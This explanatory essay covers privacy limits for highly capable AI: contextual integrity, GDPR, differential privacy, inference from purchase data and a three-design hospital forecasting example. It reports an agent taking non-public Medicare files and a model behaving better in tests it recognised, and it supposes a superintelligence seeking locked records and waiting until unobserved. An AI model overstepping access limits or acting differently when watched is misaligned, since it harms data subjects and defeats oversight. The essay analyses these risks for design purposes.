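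Privacy rules limit how information moves, regardless of the system's goals. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting it came from. Those norms depend on who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. If a man tells his doctor in confidence how much he drinks, the doctor would break the norms of medicine by telling the man's employer the same thing.

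One superintelligence might assist the man's doctor, employer and bank at once. What the doctor knew could then affect the employer's decisions without any message leaving the system, so designers would need barriers inside the system as well as around it. Existing norms also don't cover every new kind of inference. If a system could detect an illness from how someone typed, people would have no settled view about whether her employer's software should look for it.

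European law has more definite rules. Article 5 of the GDPR sets out a principle called purpose limitation, which requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified purposes and not use it in ways that conflict with them. Data minimisation requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for those purposes. An agent that failed the excess test by taking files its task didn't need would also violate data minimisation.

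How strict these rules are depends on the system's purpose. They could keep the hospital forecaster away from individual records, but a system meant to improve every resident's life could find some use for almost any diary, which is a good reason to reject so vague a purpose. The rules bind the organisations that use a system, and they work through regulators, courts and fines. An obedient system may comply because its principal does. A superintelligence would not have that reason to comply if it didn't care about its principal's fines or could hide what it had copied.

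### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits what anyone can learn about an individual from a published result. A procedure M that includes some randomness is ε-differentially private if

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

for every set S of possible results and every two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's record. In other words, adding or removing her record can't make any result much more likely. A smaller ε gives more protection.

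If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.105. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a woman is or isn't among the city's heart patients. After seeing the published total, the observer can be at most about 52.5% sure either way (1.105 ÷ 2.105). A common method is to add random noise to the total, with an average size of 1/ε, or 10 patients. Noise of that size hardly matters in a city with 10,000 patients, but it would make the total for a ward with five patients useless.

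Of the limits discussed here, differential privacy holds up best against greater intelligence, because its guarantee applies no matter what the observer already knows or how well it reasons. But the guarantee weakens with each result released. A hundred separate results with an ε of 0.1 can add up to an ε of 10, which allows the observer's odds to change by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000. An observer who began at even odds could become more than 99.99% sure.

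The guarantee also covers only what the system learns from the published results. Whoever holds the records has to add the noise before publishing, and a system that can steal the original records can bypass that protection. The guarantee doesn't hide general patterns either. If the statistics show that most smokers over 70 have a certain disease, a system can infer that a particular smoker over 70 probably has it, even if that person's record was never in the data.

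### Working out what it may not read

A system denied access to a record can sometimes infer what it contains from other data. Suppose 1% of residents have a certain illness, and five kinds of purchase are each three times as common among people who have it. If the purchases are otherwise unrelated, a woman who makes all five has about a 71% chance of being ill. A system allowed to read her shopping receipts could work this out without opening her medical file. In studies, AI systems have identified people from their writing, which suggests that a superintelligence would find many more such clues.

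Designers could forbid use of the receipts too, but a system with a reason to find out who is ill would then look for other clues, such as electricity bills. A system with no such reason may never try to work it out, even though it could. Limits on information therefore work much better when the system's goal doesn't reward getting around them.

### Training and published rules

Developers also try to train models to respect privacy norms. In 2025, Guangchen Lan and colleagues reported in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* that they had used only about 700 artificial examples to train models to reason about which information a task called for. The models disclosed less inappropriate information and still performed their tasks well, and the improvement carried over to a separate test of AI assistants. This is encouraging, but withholding private facts the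 model already has is a different skill from not opening other people's files.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tells them not to answer requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. The document lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude should weigh, and tells Claude not to help businesses collect their users' data in clearly illegal ways.

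Such documents show what a developer wants, which may differ from what its models do. OpenAI first published its Model Spec two years before one of its agents took non-public files from Australia's Medicare portal. A model may also override a person's refusal if it weighs that refusal against other values instead of treating it as a veto. It would matter a great deal whether training had given a superintelligence real respect for people's refusals or only a habit of holding back in situations like the training examples, because the habit might not extend to ways of obtaining data that nobody had thought to include.

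### What the limits give up

Some limits barely affect how well a system works, such as keeping the hospital forecaster away from records that wouldn't improve its forecast. Limits reduce performance more when the task requires information about a particular person. A system that couldn't read a patient's history would be a poor doctor, and one that couldn't look up a missing child's contacts would be worse at finding her.

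Competition puts pressure on whoever accepts the limit to abandon it. Suppose one insurer's system ignores people's health, while a rival's infers it from their shopping. The rival offers healthy customers a lower price and they switch. The first insurer then has to raise its prices for the customers who remain, so more of them leave, and the insurer may have to copy its rival or close. A law that bound both insurers would remove this pressure, but only if regulators could detect the inferences.

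Governments compete too, and a customer may insist on removing a limit, as the US defence department did in its dispute with Anthropic. A limited system might also have to protect people from an unlimited one. According to TRT World, Bengio thinks an AI that guards against an agent must be at least as smart as the agent, so a cautious developer would need roughly as much computing power as a reckless one. He told CBS News that companies and governments should stop developing ever more capable AI. If they all stopped, a limited system wouldn't have to match increasingly capable rivals.

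### One forecast, three designs

Suppose the health ministry is choosing between three superintelligent systems to forecast how many hospital beds it will need next winter. The ward totals are good but don't record how ill each patient is, so individual records would reduce the expected error from 2.5% to 2.2%.

The first system's goal is to make every year's forecast as accurate as possible, but the ministry has locked it out of the records. The second makes a single forecast, and its designers have set up its rewards to exclude any accuracy gained from individual records. The third, a predictor like Scientist AI, answers questions using the data the ministry gives it, which here is only the totals. If all three work as intended, their behaviour should differ as follows.

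| What happens | Locked-out system | System with no use for the records | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary day | Uses the totals and may look for a way into the archive | Uses the totals | Uses the totals when asked |
| Someone leaves the archive unlocked | Reads the records | Leaves them alone | Does nothing |
| One ward's totals go missing | Looks for the records behind them | Gives a wider margin of error | Gives a wider margin of error |
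| The ministry publishes the forecast | Starts collecting data for next year | Stops | Waits for another question |

On an ordinary day, an official who saw only the published forecasts couldn't tell the systems apart, since all three would be using the same totals. A log of attempts to open files would be more informative. The official could also make the records less useful by adding the severity of each illness to a new set of totals. The locked-out system should then stop seeking the records, while the other two would behave as before.

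These tests work only if the system doesn't recognise them. A locked-out superintelligence might suspect that the open archive was a trap and leave the records alone until it was confident nobody was watching. Claude Opus 4 behaved better in tests it recognised, and a superintelligence would probably recognise more of them. One attempt to read the records would show that a system wanted them, but a system that left them alone for a hundred nights might still want them.

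The official would learn more from how the engineers built each system. Their records should show whether training rewarded accuracy gained from private files, whether anyone selected models based on the results of their released forecasts, and which programs can fetch data for the predictor. Complete records wouldn't prove what goals a system had learned, but they would identify a system that had a reason from the start to seek the files.
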